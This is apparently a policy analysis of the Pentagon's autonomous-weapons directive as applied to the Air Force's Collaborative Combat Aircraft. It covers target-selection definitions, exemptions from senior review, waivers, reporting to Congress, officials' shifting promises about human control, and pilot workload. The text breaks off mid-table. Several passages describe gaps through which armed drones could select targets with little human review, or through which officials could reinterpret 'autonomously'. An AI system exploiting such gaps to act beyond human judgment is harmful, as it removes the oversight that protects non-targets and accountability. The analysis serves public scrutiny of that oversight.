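The central sentence has barely changed since the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which stated that weapons "shall be designed to allow" the same judgment by commanders and operators. The 2023 text replaces "shall" with "will". Human Rights Watch noted that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, while an official called the change a matter of style. That explanation is plausible because the newer text uses "will" for most of its duties.

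The 2012 text limited engagements in time, and the 2023 text added the limit on area. The 2012 text also required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would work as intended. They now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will, which Scharre considers a softer requirement. The 2023 text drops a 2012 rule on what semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed aircraft may do when they lose communications. It also changes "human operator" to "operator" in the definitions, which makes no practical difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

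According to Breaking Defense (2023), the update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group to help officials through the review. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

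### When a formation scatters

In July 2026, with the rewrite pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticized the directive's definitions and argued that they need an update because people apply them inconsistently. Officials, companies and commentators treat "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "in the loop" as interchangeable, and companies may choose whichever label helps sell a product.

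One of its examples comes from Anduril, which also makes the Fury. The company has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", since they can carry out a whole mission by themselves while a person supervises. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. The Altius therefore seems to be capable of working autonomously, but its users seem to run it as a semi-autonomous weapon. A Fury could be used the same way, and a change of orders might then be enough to change its category.

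Another question in the article is how tightly bound a specific target group has to be. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, or whether the original human choice of target no longer applies.

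Aircraft scatter much faster than tanks. Two fighters flying directly away from each other at 250 metres per second are 30 kilometres apart after a minute. If the Furies have tracked A, B, C and D continuously since the pilot selected them, the pilot's choice still identifies those four aircraft. If they lose the tracks and later find four similar fighters, the software has to determine whether they are the same ones. The definition gives no guidance on how certain the match must be, or on when the pilot has to select the targets again.

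The directive regulates individual weapon systems, but Just Security expects future weapons to work as parts of a larger network. An F-22 might detect E, software on one Fury might label it hostile, and the second Fury might fire. The pilot would have selected the target, but would have relied on a label from a different aircraft. The directive's definitions would still class the shot as semi-autonomous, even if the pilot knew nothing about where the label came from.

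## Which uses of an armed wingman need the senior review?

The senior review applies to weapons that can choose their own targets. If the Air Force wants its Furies to attack anything that meets certain criteria within a defined area, three senior Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins. A slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. If the Furies fire only at aircraft a pilot has selected, or at one particular formation, the directive exempts them from this review. Most of the difficult cases involve defensive modes, or software that can do more than its users intend.

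### Two approvals

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. All three officials in each review must approve the weapon. The directive sets no deadline for their decision.

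For the largest programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a weapon for production. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the phase of maturing the technology and reducing its risks. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. This applies however the Air Force bought the weapon, so a prototype that it sent to war would count as fielded.

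Before formal development, the officials mostly examine a design and a set of plans. They verify that the design meets the directive's rules on human judgment, time and area limits, and failures. They also check that there are plans to test it under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. The design and the way crews will use it must also account for risks to "non-targets", a requirement Scharre singles out as an important addition. In the running example, the officials would have to consider how the Furies' software treats the unidentified aircraft, E.

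Before fielding, the officials must verify that tests have shown that the displays, training and tactics allow people to exercise that judgment and obey the law of war. They also verify that lawyers have completed a full review, that someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures, and that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. The directive sets no numerical standards for these checks, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects that work to help determine how safe an autonomous weapon has to be.

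A working group supports the officials but has no vote. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the Pentagon's legal, AI and testing offices, and the Joint Staff. They must all be federal employees or serving military personnel, so Anduril and Shield AI cannot have seats. If a service asks, the group also advises it on whether a particular weapon needs the review. According to Scharre, the 2012 directive did not make clear where an official should go to ask.

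Since the group gives this advice only on request, the Air Force can apparently conclude that a CCA is exempt without consulting it. But the Air Force should have to put that conclusion in writing, because the directive requires the Pentagon's acquisition office to make sure its rules call for a written determination that a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding.

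The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Any one of the four reviewing officials may request a waiver. The 2012 text listed these officials with "and" where the 2023 text has "or", so in theory they no longer have to agree, as Scharre points out. The directive does not define an urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. But a waiver removes only the review. The Furies would still need a design that allows appropriate human judgment, realistic testing and a legal review by the Air Force, which other parts of the directive require.

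### The five schemes on the flow chart

The directive includes a one-page flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs the review. If an earlier approval already covers the weapon, or the weapon is only for semi-autonomous use, it goes straight to the ordinary acquisition process. Otherwise, three uses of autonomy are exempt: supervised defense of crewed platforms or of installations with people in them, supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Anything else goes to the senior officials, and if they refuse, nobody may develop or field it.

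| Scheme | Who or what selects the target | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot-by-shot consent | The pilot, for each missile | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Target designation | The pilot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Group designation | The pilot, by choosing one particular formation | Semi-autonomous | No, unless the software may add other aircraft |
| Area-and-time delegation | The software, using set criteria | Autonomous | Yes |
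| Supervised defense | The software, while a person can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it targets equipment and meets the exemption's other limits |

Uses that need the senior review can still be approved. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises members of Congress, says the directive requires a person to assess the operational environment and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". A pilot who checks the airspace for civilian traffic and then draws a box on the map could fit that description. The officials would have to decide whether the box, the time limit and the target criteria leave enough to the pilot's judgment.

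Area-and-time delegation could also be exempt from the review if the Furies carried jammers instead of missiles. A Fury that searched the box for enemy radars and jammed them would probably fall under the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force. It would lose that exemption if it could also fire an AIM-120 at whatever it found there.

A CCA will probably have several modes, and the directive expressly covers weapons that have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. A Fury that waits for the pilot's approval before every shot on ninety-nine missions still needs the review if the Air Force intends to use area-and-time delegation on the hundredth. Scharre reads the directive as requiring the review for any weapon with an autonomous mode.

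His summary is slightly too broad, because the same paragraph makes an exception for weapons whose intended use falls within the exemptions. If a pilot designates every target the Furies attack, and their only autonomous mode is supervised defense against incoming missiles, each of those uses is exempt by itself. Scharre himself writes that the Pentagon can put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle without special approval, even though Aegis has several modes.

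The flow chart is less clear about such a Fury, which is neither purely semi-autonomous nor purely defensive. Someone who followed the arrows literally might conclude that it needs the review. The paragraph should probably take precedence, since under the directive the chart is only an aid that "can help determine" the answer, but a cautious program manager would ask the working group.

### A fighter with a pilot inside

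Both defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets. If enemy fighter B fires a missile at one of the Furies, the missile is plainly materiel. B itself is less clear because it has a pilot.

The directive takes its definition of "materiel" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which has long defined it as the items needed to equip, operate, maintain and support military activities. Older editions listed aircraft as an example. Scharre also reads "materiel" as equipment, not people, and includes aircraft among the objects an exempt weapon may target. The 2012 directive excluded "selecting humans as targets", and he thinks the substance has stayed the same. On this reading, an exempt weapon's software may select an aircraft but not a pilot hanging from a parachute.

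Critics find this unsatisfying. Breaking Defense noted in 2023 that enemy tanks usually have people inside, and Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the publication he saw "a lot of vagueness there". The same objection applies to fighters, which also usually have people inside.

Scharre's reading is still more convincing. Patriot and Aegis, the usual examples of such defenses, can shoot at aircraft as well as missiles, and the exemption would lose much of its purpose if it excluded crewed targets. But if crewed aircraft count as "materiel," limiting the exemption to materiel targets protects almost nobody in the air. In 2003, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

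### Escorting a tanker

Suppose two Furies escort a tanker, a large aircraft that refuels others in flight and can do little to defend itself. The tanker has a crew, so the exemption for crewed platforms applies. It covers "local defense" against attacks that are time-critical or that could saturate the defenses with more threats at once than people could handle. The exemption includes "networked" defense, so the weapon doesn't have to be on the tanker.

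Shooting down a missile on its way to the tanker clearly fits this exemption. It is less clear whether the Furies may choose to attack a fighter that has not fired yet. A fighter 200 kilometres from the tanker, approaching at 250 metres per second with missiles that have a range of 150 kilometres, would need 200 seconds to get within range. The escorts should attack it before then, but a pilot can designate one target in three minutes, so there is no pressing reason to leave the choice to software.

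Twenty such fighters arriving together could be a saturation attack, which would make the exemption easier to justify. The directive doesn't define "local" or "time-critical", or give a distance for one or a number of seconds for the other.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is much looser. The vehicles must be operationally deployed, an operator must supervise the weapon, and the targets must be materiel, but the defense need not be local and the attack need not be urgent. Scharre remarked on the absence of those two limits. Without them, the Furies have more freedom to protect each other than to protect the tanker and the people in it. A fighter that approaches the tanker also approaches the Furies beside it, so planners could describe the same mode as defense of the tanker or as self-defense by the Furies.

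Kallenborn saw the same problem with a robot dog that carries supplies. Giving it an autonomous gun for self-defense wouldn't require senior approval, but the dog could then fight enemy tanks if it wandered near them. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work," he told Breaking Defense, since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defensive. A Fury flying ahead of an F-22 raises much the same problem, because its weapons could also be called defensive.

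The exemption should not stretch as far as he fears. A Fury that flies out to hunt C is attacking, whatever its mode is called. A mode that gave the pilot no usable time to intervene before launch would not qualify as supervised. But the Air Force would presumably apply these limits itself in most cases, because the senior officials who might disagree never review a weapon it classes as exempt.

### What the software can do and what people intend

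Intended use decides whether a weapon is exempt from the senior review, so a Fury whose software could choose targets unaided would be exempt if the Air Force intended all its modes to be semi-autonomous. This is fairly reasonable, because software that finds, identifies and ranks enemy aircraft for a pilot already performs most of the steps in choosing a target. A rule based on capability alone would require the review for many weapons that nobody intends to use autonomously.

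The weakness is that intentions can change in a war. Just Security describes the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. A 2021 UN report described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there. The manufacturer disputes this and states that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

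The directive guards against such a change. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American military operations around the world, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions unless that use or change is specifically approved. Without that approval, a general who ordered semi-autonomous Furies to clear a box of airspace by themselves would violate the directive, even if the pilot could switch them to that mode with one tap. A software lock would be a stronger safeguard than an order, but the directive does not expressly require one.

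The label "semi-autonomous" in public sources is a poor guide to what the Air Force intends. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* describes Anduril's prototype as "designed to be semi-autonomous" in a sentence about its first flight. Defense Daily's *Air Force CCA Mission Autonomy Phase Begins* refers to "semi-autonomous flight testing" of the mission software. Both phrases may refer only to how the aircraft flies, which doesn't determine who selects the targets.

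### New software on an old aircraft

An approved weapon needs both approvals again if substantial changes take it outside the scope of what the officials approved. The directive lists changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets, or to the countermeasures it is likely to face. Scharre calls the addition of this requirement "particularly consequential". But the directive doesn't define "substantially", and whether a weapon needs new approvals depends heavily on how broadly the officials worded the original approval. Permission to attack any enemy combat aircraft would cover more changes than permission to attack two named types.

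This matters a great deal because the Air Force hopes to update the aircraft's software overnight. Fixing a misplaced symbol on the display would presumably not require a new review. Retraining the software that distinguishes fighters from airliners might, and adding military transport planes to the target criteria probably would, because it changes the set of targets. If the Air Force replaced one company's mission autonomy with another's, most of the algorithms that choose targets would change at once. That would very likely be a substantial change, although the government's software standard exists partly to make such swaps easy.

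The directive also creates some tension between speed and oversight. Before fielding, officials must verify that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But a large enough correction to the targeting software could send the weapon back through both reviews. A waiver might speed up an urgent fix, but waiving the review for every large fix would defeat the review's purpose.

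The Air Force could also begin with an exempt CCA and add autonomy later. Suppose it fields Furies that attack only designated targets, and two years later a software update allows area-and-time delegation. The update would need approval before its formal development and again before fielding, because no earlier approval would cover the new mode and the directive expressly includes autonomous weapons made by modifying non-autonomous ones.

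### From experiment to production

In January 2023, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T", meaning early science and technology work. Breaking Defense listed the CCA among programs still at that experimental stage. Taken literally, his statement is too broad, because the directive applies to the design and testing of weapons as well as their use. He probably meant that only the senior review doesn't cover S&T, since he then explained that the approvals come before formal development and before fielding.

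The CCA is now well past early research. Both designs have been under production contracts since June 2026, so they have almost certainly passed their preliminary design reviews. If the Air Force plans to give these aircraft an autonomous mode that needs review, it should already have obtained the first approval or a waiver.

The Air Force needs the second approval only before fielding, so the contracts do not require it. The missile shots and the F-22 demonstration did not require it either, because they were tests.

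The mission software complicates this timetable because officials in the first review have to consider how the weapon selects and engages targets, and the Air Force is not due to choose its main supplier of mission autonomy until 2027. The Air Force could treat the aircraft now in production as semi-autonomous and seek a review later if it wants an autonomous mode. It could also have obtained approval for a broad concept before choosing the software. The published contract announcements do not show which course it took.

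### What the public and Congress can find out

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a senior review, a waiver or a written exemption for any CCA. The lack of a record is weak evidence either way, because the Pentagon does not discuss individual weapons. It was more open in 2019, when a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. By September 2023, the department said it "cannot comment" on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. A month earlier, a senior Pentagon official had said that the process had started, but would not discuss it because it was "not unclassified". Officials were still "tight-lipped" at the end of 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) reported.

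Just Security found no report that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but it also found no direct Pentagon denial.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", in a report NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That cannot be true of every American weapon, since Phalanx guns have an automatic mode. The official was answering questions about how the military chooses targets, and the statement does not establish what the Air Force will let a CCA do once it enters service.

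Congress is entitled to more information under section 1066 of the defense act for fiscal 2025, which requires the Secretary of Defense to report every year to the congressional defense committees. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, and the duty ends on 31 December 2029. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the text under the title *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The reports must list all lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved under the directive and all that have received waivers, with the dates of each, as well as weapons under review and those that failed to win approval. The Secretary must submit the reports in unclassified form but may add a classified annex, and section 1066 does not require anyone to publish them. There appears to be no public confirmation that the first report reached the committees.

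The next year's act required faster notice of waivers. Under section 1061, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the Secretary must notify the committees within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason for it, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The section also extended the yearly lists to cover legal reviews, including any that officials have waived. If the Deputy Secretary waived the senior review for Furies during a crisis, the 30-day limit means the committees might learn of it only after the aircraft had fought.

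In *The NDAA*, an analysis of the annual defense acts, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that this rule does not require a new notice when officials extend a waiver beyond its expected duration. An open-ended waiver could therefore last for years without further scrutiny, so they recommend requiring updates. They also report that the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 act sets detailed rules for autonomous weapons but does not directly address the waiver, which leaves its future unclear.

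For CCAs, the exemptions may be the bigger gap in reporting to Congress. The yearly lists cover weapons that officials have reviewed, are reviewing or have excused from review by a waiver. A Fury that the Air Force had classed as semi-autonomous, or as autonomous only in self-defense, would appear on none of them. The Air Force should have a written determination explaining the exemption, but neither section 1066 nor section 1061 requires it to send that determination to Congress. If a complete and accurate report listed no CCA, committee members still could not tell from it whether the aircraft can choose a target by itself.

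## What have officials said about who authorizes lethal force?

Since 2022, officials have repeatedly promised that a person will decide when a CCA uses its weapons, but their promises differ. Some have said that a human will approve every shot. Others have said that a human will select the targets, which can let the software decide when to fire. Others have said only that a human will supervise. The loosest promise is that a human remains responsible, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without knowing it is happening.

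### The round table of 2022

Kunkel gave some of the earliest detailed assurances at a Pentagon round table in November 2022, where he also described the "live, live, die" order. He promised "a person that consents to weapons coming off an airplane" whenever the Air Force used lethal force, DefenseScoop reported. Read plainly, this means that somebody approves each shot, and he set no time limit.

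Jobe was more cautious. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying that an attack would involve "a human on the loop for the foreseeable future", which means the human only supervises. TWZ's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say (Updated)* gives its reporter's impression, from attending the same event, that people would stay heavily "in the loop". Jobe then said "in or on the loop" and added that a person would target a particular track. Across these remarks, he promised that a human would select the targets but not that a human would approve every launch.

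Jobe said he did not see "a path right now" to a fully autonomous drone that would fight effectively and respect American values and the law of armed conflict. "Right now" allows for the possibility that better software might one day do both. He also described a person in a nearby cockpit pressing a button or marking something on a screen, "at least early on". He may have meant only that the controls could change or that the person could later sit somewhere else.

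The officers at the round table wanted CCAs to take off, land, hold formation and plan routes by themselves, and none opposed autonomy in general. The U.S. Air Force's *CCA Background Briefing Transcript (FINAL)* records the argument that a CCA "with a lot of autonomy" changes how the service manages risk, because at some point in a fight the pilot of a crewed jet has to weigh the mission against survival. Major General Heather Pringle, who ran the Air Force's research laboratory, said the service would keep looking for "the next level of autonomy and the next". Jobe called the requirements a "base hit", meaning that the Air Force had deliberately started with modest ones. His assurances are therefore safest to read as promises about the first CCAs.

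### Always in control

A year later, the Pentagon was planning to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones under a program called Replicator. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, wrote that officials insisted humans would always be in control. He also found that few scientists, industry experts or Pentagon officials disputed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Both can be true only if "control" includes watching a weapon that picks its own targets. The experts he consulted expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into this kind of supervisory role.

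Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, made a similar promise in May 2024, when he rode in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software was flying. He said there would always be human oversight in the system when weapons are used, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). The promise has no time limit, but it requires little, since a pilot who watches two Furies choose their own targets is arguably providing oversight. The wording is also the reporter's paraphrase, so the exact terms may not be Kendall's. Kendall, who has also warned that human decisions may be too slow for future air combat, left office in January 2025.

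### From testing to combat

When the Air Force began flying inert missiles on its CCAs in early 2026, it promised that a human would retain authority over weapons release "throughout development and testing" (U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*). The promise did not extend to combat, which may not be significant because the whole announcement was about tests. But the only assurance the Air Force gave there about later use was that it had designed the CCA to operate within the command structures and legal frameworks that govern all its weapons. Those frameworks include the directive, which does not rule out weapons that choose their own targets.

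In July, after the first missile shot, the U.S. Air Force dropped the limit. It said that the release decision rests "exclusively" with a human operator, that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons", and that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". This is the strongest assurance the service has given. Breaking Defense took it to mean that human operators will have to make any future decision to fire.

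The Air Force will find it hard to keep the "at all times" promise literally. A datalink can drop out for a few seconds even without jamming, and the operator can't send commands until it returns. The Air Force could still keep the promise in spirit if a Fury did not fire during the gap.

The July promise appears in the body of the announcement and is not attributed to a named official. The two generals quoted there, Wilsbach and White, talk mostly about the program's progress. White's remark that a CCA can run the weapon sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters" is much looser than the promise.

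Before the July shot, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who works on CCAs at Air Combat Command, described the pilot's role at an aerospace conference in San Diego. According to Aerospace America, he said that software can help identify threats and recommend attacks, but that operators still validate that a target is hostile and authorize the release. Most of the other assurances concern only the release. If the software wrongly labels the unidentified aircraft, E, as an enemy, a pilot can keep the July promise just by approving the shot, while Borger's version would require the pilot to check the label first.

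Major Trent McMullen, a test pilot at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, told the same audience that his teams require autonomous software to request permission before each simulated shot. This includes software trained to fight through deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Eglin uses the XQ-58, another uncrewed jet, as a stand-in for a CCA, and in its most recent trial an F-15E and an F-16 fought alongside two of them. McMullen's account is better evidence than a press release because it describes how his teams set up the software. However, it concerns experiments, and programmers can remove the permission request more easily than they can add the ability to fight.

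### The Pentagon's answer in June 2026

A Pentagon official gave the broadest assurance when Bloomberg asked about new targeting doctrine that foresees AI initiating some actions. According to NDTV, the official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets.

The first half of that answer depends on what counts as a critical decision. Sending armed Furies into an area of airspace surely counts, but the official did not say whether each shot fired there would too. In the second half, the official said that humans select the targets, but the statement covers only current practice and only what the department calls AI. The Pentagon presumably does not count the Phalanx gun's automatic mode as AI, and it might likewise exclude a CCA's targeting software if that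 software followed fixed rules.

The official added that commanders "remain in charge of every decision", thereby promising that they would be responsible. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said on the same day that new AI tools would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". His statement sounds close to the directive but leaves unclear whose judgment he meant and what that person would have to decide.

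Officials said less about the subject in the autumn. ExecutiveGov reported that after the F-22 demonstration in October, Meink praised the "unprecedented speed" of the work and Wilsbach spoke of testing often and learning fast. Neither quotation covers who authorizes a shot. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes Wilsbach on the program's momentum after the November shot.

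The lack of a promise in a few short quotations is poor evidence that the policy has changed. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that on 1 December, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, still referred in passing to "the individual that's responsible for making lethal decisions" while discussing pilots' workload.

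### What the manufacturers have said

The two manufacturers have described their own tests but have made no comparable promise about combat. They could hardly make one, since the Air Force decides how it uses the aircraft. In Anduril's statement on the July shot, Shushnar said that an operator tasked the Fury to engage a target and the aircraft fired "as instructed", which means that a human chose the target for that shot.

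General Atomics has put more emphasis on what its software can do. After the MQ-20 flight of February 2026, the president of its aircraft division, David Alexander, praised autonomy's ability to use the drone's sensors "to make independent decisions and execute commands from the F-22", according to SlashGear. He did not say which decisions were independent, and they may have concerned only the flight path. The threats were simulated. General Atomics sells autonomy, so it has a reason to present its software as independent, while an air force facing questions about killer robots has a reason to present the same software as under human control.

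### The promises and the written rule

For each statement, the table shows what the official promised a human will do, and whether the statement would still be true under area-and-time delegation, in which the pilot draws a box on the map and the Furies choose targets inside it.

| Date | Speaker | What a human does | Time limit | True under area-and-time delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Kunkel, Air Force | Approves every shot | None | Only if one consent can cover several missiles |
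| November 2022 | Jobe, Air Force | Selects the target and at least supervises | "For the foreseeable future" | Supervision yes, selection no |
| May 2024 | Kendall, Air Force | Supervises | None ("always") | Yes, while somebody can watch |
| February 2026 | Air Force announcement | Keeps authority over release | Development and testing | Yes |
| February 2026 | General Atomics (manufacturer) | Gives the drone commands | One demonstration | Yes |
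| 2026, before July | Borger, Air Force | Confirms the target is hostile and approves the shot | Describes current practice | No |
| June 2026 | Pentagon official | Makes critical decisions and selects targets | "Always" for the first, present tense for the second | First arguably, second no |
| July 2026 | Air Force announcement | Decides on every release | None | No, on its plain meaning |
| July 2026 | White, Air Force | Sets the parameters | None | Yes |
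| July 2026 | Anduril (manufacturer) | Selects the target | One test | No |

Several of these promises go further than the directive, which does not require a person to approve every shot and allows software to select targets if the weapon passes the senior review. Aerospace America's account of Borger's talk describes the directive as requiring humans to remain in control of lethal decisions, but the text does not say this. That description is more accurate for a CCA that the Air Force classes as semi-autonomous, because an operator must then select every target or target group, though the Fury could still control when it fires.

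The July promise that a CCA will never employ weapons autonomously is also stricter than the directive because it prevents the aircraft from defending autonomously under human supervision, a use the directive often exempts from senior review. The Air Force has therefore publicly ruled out a capability it could probably field without asking the senior officials. This may matter little at first, because a Fury would struggle to hit an incoming air-to-air missile with an AIM-120. It would matter more if later CCAs carried weapons made for self-defense.

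Kendall's promise of oversight is harder to rank against the directive. Oversight is less demanding than judgment, since a person can watch a screen without judging anything. But the directive does not require anyone to watch an autonomous weapon during an attack, as long as the weapon stays within its limits. If Kendall meant that someone would watch whenever a CCA fired, he promised something the directive does not require.

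### If the pilot only draws a box

Suppose the Air Force allowed area-and-time delegation, and the Furies found and shot down A, B and C without further orders. White's statement would accurately describe the attack, because the box, the ten minutes and the target criteria are all parameters the pilot defined. The February promise would also hold, if it applied in combat, because the pilot had the authority to cancel the permission. Borger's account would be false, because no operator had checked that A was hostile.

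Kunkel's and the Air Force's promises about release leave more room for argument. A spokesperson could say that the pilot decided on all three releases by drawing the box. That reading strains the phrase "exclusively with a human operator", and it is even harder to reconcile with the statement that CCAs will not employ weapons autonomously, because the directive would class such a Fury as an autonomous weapon.

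The spokesperson's best defense would be to use "autonomously" in a different sense from the directive. The speakers in San Diego had already distinguished autonomy that follows human intent from artificial intelligence with independent agency. If "autonomously" means with independent agency, the Air Force could claim that a Fury attacking whatever meets the pilot's criteria is not acting autonomously, because it is following the pilot's intent. A promise that a human operator will select each target before a CCA fires at it would be much harder to reinterpret.

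## How many armed aircraft can one pilot supervise?

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey told a conference on military simulation that "a massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators' ability to do everything the Air Force needs from them in real time. He was speaking about operators in general before turning to CCAs. He expects the Air Force to collect data from a huge number of sensors, make some sense of it and pass it to the person who decides what to shoot. If that choice isn't "a largely intuitive decision" for someone in the heat of battle, he said, the system probably isn't good enough yet, Trevithick reports. Cropsey's model is the phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

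This concern predates the aircraft. In 2022, Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, argued that the Air Force must make sure directing drone wingmen does not overwhelm pilots, according to *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022).

An "intuitive" decision can be good or bad. An experienced pilot may recognize an attacking formation at a glance after years of practice. A red symbol beside an "approve" button also makes the decision feel easy, but it encourages approval by reflex.

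### From one wingman to eight

The Air Force plans to pair two CCAs with each fighter, though tests suggest that pilots may be able to command more, according to Military Times' *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (2026). In March 2023, General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, wanted pilots to learn to work with one CCA before taking on two or more, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signals intelligence*. Kendall and other leaders talked of two to five.

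In January 2025, Kunkel, by then the Air Force's director of force design, said the workable ratios were "bigger than we thought". The exact number is classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. Lockheed Martin's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said the same day that an F-35 can already control up to eight drones. A Mitchell Institute paper had suggested six or seven. In December 2026, Trevithick still found it unclear how many the Air Force expects one person to manage.

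Taiclet's figure of eight is weak evidence of how many aircraft a pilot can supervise. He credited the F-35's data processing, storage and connectivity, so eight may be the number the jet's electronics can handle. His company also sells the jet. Kunkel's claim is more relevant because he said that fairly simple autonomy had cut pilots' workload enough for them to use the drones effectively. But he did not say whether the pilots in those tests and simulations had to approve each shot.

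The flights the Air Force has publicized involved fewer aircraft. At Eglin, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58s in an air combat training scenario, according to Hodges in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*. The F-22 demonstration in October 2026 used one Fury.

There may never be a single ratio of aircraft to pilots. Defense Daily reported that James Slife, then a senior Air Force general, told reporters the ratio could depend on the mission and the type of CCA. Leading eight unarmed drones that carry sensors is a very different job from leading eight that repeatedly need authorization to fire.

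### Neglect time and interaction time

Military drones used to need at least one operator each. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for complex operations, describes demonstrations by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some trials took place without communications or GPS. One commander can supervise several aircraft only if each can continue by itself while the commander is busy with another.

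Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, two computer scientists who studied robots, expressed the idea as a formula for "fan-out", the number of vehicles one person can handle:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to it before it can work alone again. If each aircraft can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others before returning to the first, and so can supervise five in all.

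Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell showed in 2008 that this is too optimistic, because aircraft often have to wait for attention. The operator may need a moment to remember what an aircraft was doing, may be busy with a different one, or may not notice that it needs help. Their correction adds the waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the same operator can handle three aircraft (60 ÷ 30 + 1). In the simulation, counting the waits cut the predicted number of aircraft by up to two thirds, and the waits occurred mainly because operators lost track of the situation.

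Both formulas assume an operator with no other job, but a fighter pilot also has to fly a jet and stay alive. Task & Purpose's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots* describes a control stick whose switches offer about sixteen choices, and a radio filled with calls from other jets and from controllers. In the example without waiting, each aircraft takes 15 seconds of attention in every 75, or a fifth of the operator's time. A pilot who needs half their time to fly the jet could manage two aircraft instead of five.

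The formulas also treat the aircraft as independent, although CCAs have to avoid each other and divide up targets. In an experiment in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, operators on the ground found three drones fairly manageable and more than six harder. The paper attributes this mainly to interactions between drones, which it says grow exponentially. If the interactions are between pairs of drones, they grow more slowly than that but still steeply, from 3 pairs with three drones to 15 with six and 28 with eight.

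### When every aircraft wants an answer

Better software helps with routine control because it lengthens neglect time. A CCA that can hold formation, avoid bad weather and find its way home may need no attention for ten minutes. Better software does much less to reduce the work of approving shots, because under the U.S. Air Force's July promise, a CCA that is ready to fire needs a person however well it flies. Better sensors could add to that work, since a CCA that finds more targets may generate more requests to fire.

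Suppose each CCA requests permission every 20 seconds, and the pilot needs 8 seconds to make a sound judgment on each request. The table shows how quickly one pilot runs out of time as the number of aircraft increases.

| Armed CCAs | Judgment needed in every 20 seconds | Time left to fly and fight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |
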